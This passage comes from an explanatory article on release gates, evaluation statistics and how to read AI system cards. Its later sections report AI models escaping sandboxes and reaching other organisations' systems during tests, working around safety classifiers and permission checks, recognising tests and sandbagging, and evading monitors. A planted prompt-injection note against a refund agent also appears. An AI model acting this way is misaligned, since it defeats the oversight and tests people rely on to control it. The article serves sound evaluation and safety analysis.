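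Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations of healthcare and finance agents. Each took one set of adversarial tests to compute its index and a different set to decide whether it passed or failed. Two of them had an index of 80:

| Agent | Behaviour | Context | Compliance | Governance | Index | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, weakest model | 52 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 80 | Failed |
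| Finance, mid-sized model | 96 | 72 | 75 | 79 | 80 | Passed |

An approver who saw only the index could not tell these agents apart, although one had performed badly in its tests and the other well.

Bousetouane reports an AUROC of 0.98 for the index, where 1 is perfect sorting, and only 0.80 for the behaviour rating alone. The published ratings contradict the second figure. Every agent that failed had a behaviour rating of about 52 or less, and every agent that passed had at least 96, so the behaviour rating alone separates the 12 agents perfectly. Bousetouane also credits the hard-block cap with raising the AUROC from 0.97 to 0.98, although the cap did not change any of the 12 scores.

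The study therefore provides no evidence that the other three ratings improve the prediction. It was very unlikely to show a benefit from the governance rating, because the unseen tests measured behaviour, while an owner and a rollback plan matter mainly after something has gone wrong. A company may have good reasons to require both, but it can do that with a rule instead of scoring them.

### Gates without an overall score

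*AGO AI Quality Gate* comes from Protom, which sells assessments that use the gate. A team sets each metric to one of three modes: observe, review or block. Some failures always block a release, even if someone has set the metric to observe by mistake. These include leaked personal data, successful prompt injections and missing required documents.

Each test case then gets one of four outcomes: promote, manual review, block or not evaluable. One blocked case blocks the whole run. If no case has a result, the run is not evaluable. Otherwise, if nothing is blocked but some case needs review or has no result, the run goes to a person. AGO promotes a run only when every case's outcome is promote, so a run with missing evidence is never promoted automatically.

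This rule is strict. If each of 200 cases independently has a 99% chance of promotion, all 200 will be promoted only 13% of the time. A team that sets noisy metrics to "review" will review nearly every release. "Review" and "block" are better reserved for failures that should change the decision.

Srivastava goes further and rejects composite scores altogether. R-BED, a trademarked method with no track record, sorts evidence into 13 categories that nobody may weight or multiply. No amount of business benefit can offset a breach of an absolute prohibition.

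| Method | How it combines results | Missing evidence | What stops a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maiorano's harness | Weighted average | Left out of the average and listed | Policy violation or regression past a limit |
| ProofAgent Index | Geometric mean | Blocks release | Hard block or low score |
| AGO | Worst outcome of any case | Manual review or not evaluable | Critical failure |
| R-BED | Claims checked against eight rules | Claim is unresolved | For full release, any refuted claim or unresolved prohibition |

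### When a single number helps

A single score lets a team rank ten versions of a prompt, and a score that moves from 71 to 78 over a quarter is easier to follow than 20 separate charts. Choosing weights also forces people to state how much cost matters compared with, for example, response time. They might otherwise decide this case by case to suit the release they want.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) accepts weighted and geometric averages only as secondary summaries, which should appear alongside the component scores and should not override hard gates. It also recommends publishing the weights before the evaluation and checking whether other plausible weights would change the result. Its possible decisions include having a person verify critical fields or automating only low-risk documents, which are often better than a plain yes or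 no.

A single number can be misleading because very different systems can share it, as the two agents with an index of 80 did. An average can also be far from almost every individual result. In *How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent*, Maiorano (2026) scored 15 conversations from 0 to 5 and got a mean of 3.6, but ten conversations scored 5, four scored 0, and only one scored near the mean.

I think a sensible division of labour follows from this.

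 A score can rank candidates that have already met every required limit, but it should not decide whether they have met them.

### AGO's regression gate

AGO also has a statistical check for whether the candidate is worse than the baseline. It works in three steps:

1. For each category of cases, the gate makes the same Bayesian calculation as the interval described earlier. After k passes in n cases, the plausible pass rates follow a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, which statisticians call a beta-binomial posterior.
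2. It draws a pass rate for each category at random from these distributions and combines the categories by weight. It does this many times for both versions.
3. It counts how often the candidate's rate falls below the baseline's by more than a tolerance δ.

The share of draws in the third step is the regression risk:

ρ = P(p_B < p_A − δ)

Here p_A is the baseline's pass rate, p_B is the candidate's, and δ is normally three percentage points. The gate blocks the candidate if ρ is at least 0.8, sends it for review if ρ is at least 0.5, and otherwise promotes it. A stricter profile lowers the review threshold to 0.4. This check never overrides a critical failure.

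In the original refund example, the baseline passed 196 of 200 cases and the candidate passed 190. If all 200 cases form one category, ρ, the probability that the candidate is more than three points worse, is about 0.48. The default profile would still promote the candidate, and the stricter profile would send it to a person.

The number of random draws matters when ρ is this close to a threshold. Protom's simulation used 121 draws per comparison, which gives ρ a standard error of about 0.045, so this candidate could easily have gone to review under the default profile with a different random seed. Recording the seed lets others repeat the result but doesn't make it less arbitrary. Ten thousand draws would reduce the error to 0.005 with almost no extra computation.

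### How often the gate is wrong

Protom simulated suites of 20 to 200 cases with three categories, in which the baseline's true pass rates were 90%, 85% and 80%. The candidate was five points worse in every category, unchanged, or five points better. Each combination ran 1,000 times. For comparison, a simple rule promoted any candidate whose observed pass rate was no more than three points below the baseline's. These are the percentages of candidates promoted by the simple rule and by AGO's stricter profile:

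| Cases | Worse: simple | Worse: AGO | Unchanged: simple | Unchanged: AGO | Better: simple | Better: AGO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8 | 33.0 | 59.7 | 51.4 | 76.7 | 71.5 |
| 30 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 56.3 | 52.7 | 82.3 | 78.9 |
| 50 | 38.1 | 34.5 | 67.9 | 60.7 | 89.7 | 85.1 |
| 100 | 38.4 | 29.9 | 76.6 | 70.0 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 200 | 29.3 | 22.2 | 82.1 | 76.2 | 99.8 | 99.4 |

The simple rule promoted 29% to 42% of the worsened candidates. AGO's stricter profile promoted 22% to 35% of them, but it also held back 24% to 49% of the candidates that had not changed. AGO's default profile promoted 30% to 44% of the worsened candidates, which is no better than the simple rule.

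Most of the stricter profile's advantage probably comes from its strictness rather than the Bayesian calculation. By a normal approximation, the simple rule with its tolerance cut from three points to two would promote about 21% of worsened candidates and 73% of unchanged ones at 200 cases, close to AGO's 22% and 76%.

Even with 200 cases, AGO blocked only 36% of the worsened candidates outright and sent another 42% to manual review. Much of the protection therefore depends on whether reviewers can recognise a regression when the statistics are inconclusive.

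### What 20 to 200 cases can support

Small suites contain too little information for any formula to do much better. *AgentDevel* (2026) instead bases its release gate on the individual cases that flip between pass and fail, and leaves the thresholds to the team. It also keeps a separate set of test cases out of every release decision and uses it once, at the end of development.

Flips have limits of their own. As *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) points out, an exact paired test at the usual 5% level needs at least six changed cases, all in the same direction, before it can show a difference. That sets a floor on the drop that a suite can establish:

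| Cases in suite | Smallest drop that six broken cases represent |
|---|---|
| 20 | 30 points |
| 50 | 12 points |
| 100 | 6 points |
| 200 | 3 points |

In practice, the candidate usually fixes some cases while breaking others, which makes the smallest detectable drop larger. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compared two methods on 200 questions and found that 35 results changed, 18 one way and 17 the other. With that much disagreement, the comparison could reliably detect only differences of about 8.3 points or more.

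AGO promotes a candidate unless there is enough evidence that it is worse. A team can instead use a *non-inferiority* test, which promotes the candidate only if there is enough evidence that it is not much worse. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) sets out such a test for comparing configurations. The team fixes a margin in advance, which is the largest drop it will accept, and the candidate passes only if the lower confidence bound on the change rules out a larger drop. On the harder refund suite, where the baseline passed 180 cases and the candidate 174, the one-sided 95% lower bound is −6.1 points, so the candidate would fail with a margin of three points.

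This test would almost never promote a candidate that was really five points worse. But with 200 cases and 7% of results changing between versions, it would also reject about half of the candidates that were exactly as good as the baseline. Neither approach makes up for having too few cases, so the team has to decide which mistake is worse. For curt replies, it might accept AGO's default. For wrong refunds, it should require evidence that the candidate is safe, and most of that evidence will have to come from tests of the payment controls.

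A suite of 20 cases can catch a broken tool or a forgotten instruction, but it can't show that the new version is as good as the old one.

### A gate in use for 38 runs

Simulations assume that the team is measuring the right things. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, another of Maiorano's papers, follows a real gate through 38 test runs on a marketing assistant that had not yet launched. The runs covered more than 20 internal releases in four weeks. The gate had five limits:

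| Measure | Required | Rollback below |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 80% | 56% |
| Context kept across research questions | 90% | 63% |
| Safety cases passed | 95% | 66.5% |
| Answers that cite evidence when they should | 80% | 56% |
| 95th-percentile response time | Under 15 seconds | See below |

The gate promoted a build that met every limit, rolled back one that fell below 70% of any limit, and held anything in between for a person to examine. The published pseudocode also applies the 70% rule to response time, so a literal copy would roll back a build for answering in under 10.5 seconds. The real gate evidently worked differently, since it promoted a build that took 8.0 seconds.

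The gate promoted 36 runs, rolled back two and held none. Both rollbacks came at the start, in runs where the assistant succeeded at 100% of its tasks but cited evidence in only 50% of the answers that needed it. The separate limit on evidence triggered these rollbacks. An average of the four percentage measures would have been about 87%, which would have looked acceptable.

Maiorano then recalculated the decisions with parts of the gate removed. Without the evidence limit, the gate would have promoted all 38 runs. Removing the safety limit changed no decisions. This supports the evidence limit less than it seems to, because the study counts a build as a severe failure when the gate rolls it back, and evidence coverage was the only reason for either rollback. The result does not show that the two builds would have harmed users more than the other 36.

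The safety limit was also rather loose. In all but two very small runs, the assistant passed 96% to 98% of its safety cases, so the gate kept promoting builds that failed some of them. A build could have failed 30% of its safety cases and only been put on hold.

As the main suite grew from 59 cases to 133, task success tended to fall. It was between 98.3% and 100% with 59 cases, went as low as 91.5% with 106, and was 95.5% and 98.5% in the two runs with 133. The trend is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004). Maiorano attributes it to harder cases, which is plausible, but can't rule out that the assistant got worse because the study had no unchanged core of cases.

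Response times rose too, reaching 14.6 seconds against the limit of 15. Maiorano had set that limit because people in earlier trials gave up on slower answers. In the follow-up study, Maiorano reports raising it to 25 seconds as the suite grew. The size of the suite doesn't affect how long customers will wait, so the release report should list a change like this separately and justify it.

The follow-up also used language models to play customers with particular goals. In one synchronized run, response quality on the fixed questions had almost no correlation with quality in these conversations (0.14). An assistant might correctly name the highest-scoring option but, when asked to apply it, only explain where the settings were. Maiorano combines the tests conservatively, so a rollback result from any test blocks the release. But in practice only the fixed questions block a release automatically,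 and people consider the other results.

### Comparing the gate with people

Maiorano also asked two people and a language-model judge to assess 60 responses without seeing the gate's verdicts. The gate had passed 40 of the responses and failed 20. The judge agreed with the gate 63.3% of the time, for a kappa of 0.13, which is little better than chance. The published agreement figures imply these counts:

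| Assessor | Accepted, of 40 the gate passed | Accepted, of 20 the gate failed | Kappa with the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 34 (85%) | 14 (70%) | 0.17 |
| Second person | 36 (90%) | 18 (90%) | 0.00 |
| Language-model judge | 31 (78%) | 13 (65%) | 0.13 |

The second person accepted 90% of the responses in both groups, so the gate's verdict did not help predict that person's judgment. The two people agreed on 83.3% of the responses, with a kappa of 0.36.

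Maiorano attributes the disagreement to the gate and the assessors checking for different things. Of the gate's 20 failures, 16 were slow responses and four came from problems such as a question going to the wrong internal agent, neither of which is visible in the text. The judge rejected nine responses that the gate had passed, for faults such as invented product features, cut-off answers and replies in the wrong language. This explains the low kappa, but it is also a serious gap in the gate, because invented features are among the problems a release gate most needs to catch.

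The study is good evidence that a small team can run such a gate routinely, at about seven minutes per run, but much weaker evidence that the gate makes the right decisions. It covers one system for four weeks and does not compare the gate with any other method. One person designed the gate, ran the study and analysed the results, and the team that built the assistant also wrote its questions. No promoted build was later rolled back, but the assistant had no outside customers who could have shown that a promotion was a mistake.

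### R-BED's outcomes and rules

Srivastava allows five decisions:

- *Deploy*: operate within the stated limits.
- *Restrict*: operate only under extra conditions on scope, exposure, duration and population.
- *Escalate*: pass the decision to someone with more authority.
- *Remediate*: fix a named problem and have someone independent retest it.
- *Stop*: suspend or retire the system.

Eight rules determine when a company may choose Deploy or Restrict:

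| Rule | What it requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | A named person authorizes the release, with a date and an expiry. |
| 2 | The record lists what would invalidate the authorization and how the company would notice. |
| 3 | Deploy requires that no material claim is refuted and that every absolute prohibition has support. |
| 4 | Deploy requires that no claim about severe or irreversible harm is unresolved. |
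| 5 | Restrict needs stated limits. If a claim about severe or irreversible harm is refuted or unresolved, a proven control outside the model must also prevent that harm. |
| 6 | A safeguard counts only if there is evidence that it works. |
| 7 | Where severe or irreversible harm is possible, the evidence can't all come from the team that built the system, and the approver can't own the evaluation or the business. |
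| 8 | The record gives an upper bound for the remaining risk or says that it is unknown. It never silently assumes zero. |

The fifth rule prevents the common mistake of treating a small pilot as a safeguard in itself. Releasing an agent to 5% of customers limits how many people it can harm, but does nothing to protect the people in that 5%.

A company can make an exception to a rule if it records the reason, the approver and an expiry date. The exception doesn't change the status of any claim, so an approver may accept an unresolved risk but can't relabel it as supported.

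### The refund agent's release report

Under these rules, Srivastava's refund agent gets a restricted pilot on 5% of tickets for 30 days. It can't get a full release because unauthorized refunds are absolutely prohibited, and nobody has shown that they never go through. The sample below adds names, dates and the comparison on ordinary tickets to Srivastava's example.

| Refund agent, build 2.4 | |
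|---|---|
| Decision | Restrict: pilot on 5% of tickets. Full release not approved. |
| Approver | Helen Brandt, chief risk officer, who owns neither the tests nor customer support |
| Dates | Decided December 4, 2026. Starts December 7, 2026, and expires at the end of January 5, 2027. |
| System tested | Exact versions of the model, prompt, tools, permissions, data and controls, with the configuration hash |
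| Conditions | A person approves every refund. The server-side checks on refunds and account access stay on. The team reviews attempted and completed refunds daily and runs a detection drill weekly. |
| Grounds for withdrawal | An over-limit refund completes, a drill fails, or the model, refund tool or authorization service changes version. |
| Remaining risk | Over-limit refunds: at most 6.0% of forced attempts. Harm from the refund policy itself: unknown. |
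| Gaps | No count of valid refunds lost to the new check. No agreed threshold for the detection drill. |
| Attachments | Results for every case, security assessment, privacy assessment |

| Claim | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A planted note cannot cause an over-limit request | November 20: 3 of 20 notes did. December 1: notes still do. | Refuted, but contained by the server |
| The server lets through at most 10% of over-limit refunds | December 1: 0 of 60 forced attempts, upper bound 6.0%, independent reviewer | Supported within bounds |
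| At most 10% of forced attempts expose another customer's data | December 1: 0 of 60, upper bound 6.0%, independent reviewer | Supported within bounds |
| No unauthorized refund ever goes through | No production-like evidence | Unresolved |
| The error rate on ordinary tickets is less than one point above the baseline's | December 1, 200 cases: 3.0 points higher (95% interval −0.6 to +6.6) | Unresolved |

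Srivastava makes broader release depend on evidence for the fourth claim and the risk owner's approval. Under the third rule, the first claim should also block broader release because it is still refuted. The company would have to make the model resist planted notes or argue openly that the claim is no longer material now that the server keeps the problem contained. Deleting the claim from the next report without explanation would defeat the rule's purpose.

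The pilot is also unlikely to settle the fourth claim. If the company handles 20,000 tickets a month, the pilot will cover about 1,000, of which perhaps ten will be over-limit or wrong-account requests. Even if the system handles all ten correctly, the failure rate could still be as high as about 26%. The company should use the 30 days to run the varied attacks and review the code, as the payment check still requires. If that work isn't finished by January 5, Brandt can authorize another restricted pilot, but she has no new grounds for a full release.

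## Judging a report that someone else has published

Buyers, regulators and outside researchers usually can't ask for a failed transcript or have a doubtful test rerun, as Helen Brandt can with her engineers before she signs. For the most capable models, they often have only a *system card*, the document in which a developer describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards at release.

Seven questions help a reader decide what a published result can support. The order matters because a bad answer to an early question can make the later ones irrelevant. For example, excellent outside testing is little use to a buyer if the testers tested a different system.

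1. Is the tested version the released one?
2. Which safeguards were on?
3. Who ran the tests, and what could they see?
4. What did the developer leave out or correct later?
5. Could the model tell that it was in a test?
6. Do the numbers support the conclusion?
7. Can an outsider repeat the result?

Two cards from September 2026 make a good comparison because they were published two days apart. Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on September 1, and OpenAI published its card for GPT-6 Astra on September 3. Both companies released successors in November, Anthropic with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on November 9 and OpenAI with *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) quotes and criticises the November cards in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* and *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

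### The tested version and its safeguards

The September cards answer the first three questions like this:

| | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Scores for older models may come from later versions than the ones at launch | Final snapshots, unless the card specifies otherwise |
| Safeguards | Off for jailbreaks and difficult prompts, on for tests of protections for under-18s | Depends on the test, and each section names the configuration |
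| Testers | OpenAI and outside testers, including Gray Swan | Mostly Anthropic, with outside testers including METR |

Anthropic's promise about final snapshots covers its own tests. Anthropic writes that its outside evaluators test "different iterations of the model", with harmlessness training, without it, or both. According to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, received an early version of Mythos 5.2 that was stronger at AI research than the released one. This makes METR's test a cautious test of capability, because if the stronger version probably can't automate Anthropic's research, the released one probably can't either. The test is weaker evidence of how well the released model follows rules, because later training could have made it better or worse at following them.

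A developer can reasonably publish tests with or without safeguards, but it has to label them exactly. In the summary of its card, Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 as having "more permissive safeguards" in biology and cybersecurity than Fable 5.1, but later in the card it describes Mythos 5.1 as having "no safeguards". An organisation with access to Mythos would want to know which description fits the tests, since any remaining safeguards could block some of its work.

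Test results also depend on the system prompt. Anthropic found that the safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, its chat product, improved the model's handling of harmful requests. The company with the refund agent writes its own system prompt, so it can't assume it will get the same improvement.

Developers are sometimes mistaken about their own safeguards. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months in the classifiers Anthropic uses to screen for dangerous requests. When Anthropic disclosed the gap, it also raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. A reader should therefore look for evidence that a safeguard was tested in the product, as well as a description of it.

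### Who ran the tests

Most of the evaluations in Anthropic's September card are Anthropic's own. Help Net Security names the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR as outside testers of the 5.2 models. A list of names shows that outsiders tested the models, but the reader also needs to know what each tester found.

Outside testers of GPT-6.2 Astra did not all agree with OpenAI or with each other. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's own biology tests showed little progress over GPT-6 Astra. Sequitur Research found large improvements, while SecureBio found some improvements and some regressions. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute placed the model at the frontier, but the testing company Irregular found no improvement over its predecessor. The testers used different tests, so all the results could be correct. A card that quoted only one of them would have been misleading,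 so it is worth reading the testers' own reports where they exist.

Both the September card and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, include Claude's review of the assessment. Claude may catch an inconsistency, but its review is not independent because Anthropic is assessing Claude.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

A system card covers one release, while Anthropic's 186-page risk report covers the catastrophic risks from all its models from February to July 2026. One section deals with *misalignment*, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its argument rests on eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities (the ability to do harmful things unnoticed), that severe hidden misalignment across many situations is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment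 existed. Anthropic concluded that the risk was "low", up from "very low" in its previous report. In its September system card, Anthropic attributes the increase to greater uncertainty after its models misbehaved in cybersecurity tests.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment on October 20 in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have redacted any part of the review or vetoed its publication, but it made no redactions. After Anthropic commented, METR changed some wording but none of its conclusions.

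METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Those judgments are compatible, because a misaligned model that isn't very capable may be unable to cause a catastrophe. But an argument that relies on limited capability gets weaker as models improve. According to Mowshowitz, when Anthropic updated the argument for Mythos 5.2, it acknowledged stronger covert capabilities and treated several supporting claims as weaker. It still concluded that the risk was low, reasoning that the original argument had more support than it needed. Mowshowitz accepts the conclusion for now but worries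 that a company that assesses only the latest change each time could rely on an old argument for too long. A reader shouldn't cite METR's agreement about the July models as evidence about the November ones.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR's review, readers of the public report would have had no way to discover this.

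METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence several times in 2026, with different access. The March review (METR, 2026), of a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, drew on more material than the October review. The two November documents are METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

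| Review | What METR could see | What Anthropic withheld from readers |
|---|---|---|
| March, sabotage risk | Five passages redacted from the public report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | The five passages |
| October, misalignment | The internal risk report only | Nothing from METR's review, but some examples in the risk report itself |
| November, AI research | The private risk report, extensive internal data and staff interviews | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

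METR had far more access in November than in October, but readers could see less of the evidence behind its conclusions. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which helps readers see where the gaps are. It also disclosed that much of the redacted material was open to more than one interpretation.

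Anthropic does not appear to have published a reply to the October review, but its co-founder Sam McCandlish replied to the November assessment in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made METR's work harder for others to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies speed up, which would make the risks worse. The argument is plausible, but Anthropic benefits from the secrecy and also decides what to keep secret.

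METR has little financial reason to please Anthropic. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR runs on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to models and free usage. METR still depends on those companies for access for future evaluations.

### What the developer left out

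Incomplete searches are harder to notice than redactions, which the developer usually marks. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude might have had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January. Staff found these transcripts in August while assembling material for METR.

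Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. This search is much stronger evidence than the earlier one, though it could still miss an incident that left none of the signs used in the first pass. When a developer reports finding "no other cases", a reader should look for how many records it searched and how it chose them.

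Cards also change after publication. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra had six entries in its change log by September 29, less than four weeks after release. In one, OpenAI corrected the model's scores on HealthBench, a medical test, because the original test had been misconfigured. In another, it removed a comparison chart it considered confusing and clarified that its measure of whether models reason about their graders covers only what they write down. OpenAI deserves credit for letting readers see its corrections, but anyone who copied the HealthBench scores on release day now has the wrong numbers. A buyer should save a dated copy of the card and check the log again before signing a contract.

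### When a model recognises the test

A model shows *evaluation awareness* when its words or internal activity suggest it has recognised that it is being tested. This matters because a test is useful only if the model behaves similarly outside the test.

In September 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed awareness of being tested about 13% of the time in its automated behaviour tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes how Anthropic researchers then identified patterns in the model's internal activity that seemed to represent fake or suspicious content, and suppressed them while the model ran. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Even with these patterns suppressed, it was at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests accounted for only part of its improvement.

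Evaluation awareness could affect a reported failure rate. Suppose the refund agent breaks a rule in 3 of 1,000 tests, but never when it recognises that it is being tested. All three failures must come from tests it did not recognise.

| Share of tests the agent recognises | Failure rate in the other tests |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.3% |
| 13% | 0.34% |
| 90% | 3% |
| 99% | 30% |

If the agent recognised 13% of the tests as tests, the effect is too small to worry about. If it recognised 99%, the three failures came from only ten useful tests. If it recognised every test, the results could not show how it behaves when it thinks the situation is real.

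Nobody knows how often current models recognise that they are being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and that Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict. Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's similar finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra. These measures depend on what a model reveals, and a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

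Evaluation awareness affects one of Anthropic's most encouraging results. The company ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5. Evaluation awareness could explain the entire drop from 21% only if Mythos 5.2 recognised about 85% of the scenarios as tests and never escaped in those, while Mythos 5.1 recognised none. That seems unlikely, so at least some of the improvement is probably real, but we can't tell how much from the escape rates alone.

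A model that recognises a test may behave better, but if it believes nothing is real, it may also take actions that it would otherwise avoid. In all four of Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet.

A model can also *sandbag*, or deliberately do badly on a test. In a test of dangerous abilities, this causes the opposite error, making the model look less capable than it is. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic is concerned a model might do this to improve its chances of release or reduce the monitoring it faces. Mowshowitz suspects that GPT-6.2 Astra sandbagged some biology tests because its results were uneven. Differences between the tests are a simpler explanation, and he doesn't rule them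 out. But OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag without detection when testers told it to evade the monitors, so a clean monitoring result wouldn't rule out sandbagging.

More realistic tests help, and so does evidence from real use. OpenAI's simulation of its internal coding tasks is closer to real work than an invented blackmail plot. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it caught the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of completions. That rate is low, but it allows up to 100 cases per million. It also includes only the cases the monitors caught, and METR's October review gives a reason to be cautious about that monitoring.

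### Whether the numbers support the conclusion

Many results in system cards lack a confidence interval, but a reader can often estimate one. With 1,800 independent scenarios, the 3.1% escape rate for Mythos 5.2 has a margin of about 0.8 percentage points. Claude Opus 5.5 escaped in 3.3% of them, so the results don't show that Mythos 5.2 is safer than Opus 5.5. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Mythos 5.1 is far larger than the margin.

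Some important tests use very small samples. In one biology exercise, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without Mythos 5.2, according to a passage that Mowshowitz quotes. The Wilson interval for that share is 57% to 93%. The result is also based on the participants' own opinions, and there was no comparison group working without the model.

The wording of a conclusion deserves the same attention. OpenAI dismisses a drop in GPT-6 Astra's safety score on images that combine hateful requests with text as "not statistically significant". If the test was small, OpenAI may only have had too few cases to tell whether the drop was real. Anthropic was more careful with a test in which Mythos 5.1 ran simulated influence campaigns. A version of the model without safety training scored in the range associated with a higher risk level, but Anthropic called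 the result inconclusive because the test was close to its ceiling and used simulated people.

Anthropic was less careful with Mythos 5.2. Its safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of the company's AI research, and Anthropic concludes in the card that the model does not reach it. Mowshowitz points out that the estimated speed-up was 1.88 times, with a 95% interval from 1.62 to 2.28, and that 32 of 100 refits of the calculation reached 2 or more. In Srivastava's terms, the claim that the speed-up is below 2 is unresolved. The day after the release, Anthropic acknowledged in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected rather than its current ones. A buyer of a refund agent can ignore this dispute, but a regulator who read only the card would have missed the most important update.

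### Comparing two developers

The refund company may want to use published scores to choose between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* compares them directly on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher at 5% of the cost. But OpenAI chose which results to feature, and the lead is smaller than the 9.5 points that changing only the harness added on SWE-bench Pro.

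Anthropic generally takes its rivals' scores from their own reports or from public leaderboards. This avoids the suspicion that it ran a competitor's model badly, but each developer may have used a different harness, effort setting or subset of the tasks. OpenAI warns that scores in its older cards are generally not comparable with those in its latest cards, because the policies, graders and datasets change. Comparing scores from different developers is even riskier than comparing one developer's scores over time.

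Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, tried to condense this material to the size of a trading card. They collected about 476,000 words from 22 model and system cards. Some developers reported dozens of numerical tests and others only a handful. On several familiar benchmarks, the best models scored too close to the maximum to separate. They also note that replacing these benchmarks with harder ones separates the models better but interrupts comparisons with earlier releases.

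The cards are most useful to a buyer for ruling out a model, such as one whose developer never tested it with tools or one that is unsafe without a safeguard the buyer can't use. To choose between the remaining models, the company should run them on its own refund cases, with the same tools, limits and scoring rules. The next best source is an independent test that runs the models under the same published conditions.

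### Tests that outsiders can replay

A card's readers mostly have to trust that the developer ran the tests it describes, on the model it names, and reported every result. Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check — Together!*, proposes a way to check this. Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, would have developers take three steps:

1. Publish a hash of each released snapshot as part of the model's name, and run the model in a mode that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input.
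2. Record the tests inside a trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a computer that can prove which program it ran. The record would include complete transcripts and hashes of the inputs.
3. Deposit an exact copy of the model with a third party, to be released on a schedule agreed in advance, for instance once public models are already more capable in every area of risk.

After the release, anyone could check the copy against the hash and replay the transcripts. Before then, a developer could use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show mathematically, without revealing the model, that it produced a particular output.

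The first step would help expose changes behind an unchanged model name. But a customer of a hosted model can't inspect the file on the supplier's server, so the customer also needs some proof that the server is using the file that was hashed. Replaying an agent's test also requires more than the model. For the refund agent, the record would have to include the database, the tools' responses and the time of each request.

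The third step could take years, and by then most buyers will have moved to another model. It would still discourage cheating, because developers would know that others could eventually check their results. But even a perfect replay can't show that the tests were good. If the testers never tried a planted note, replaying their transcripts won't show how the agent would respond to one.

A buyer can partly check a headline result by asking the supplier for ten of the transcripts behind it, including some failures, and running the same inputs through the product. Ten cases are far too few to confirm the reported rate, but they can reveal a different prompt, a missing safeguard or a scoring rule that the buyer wouldn't accept.

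### What developers have to publish

Anthropic has a compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Both sets of rules focus on the largest models and the most serious risks.

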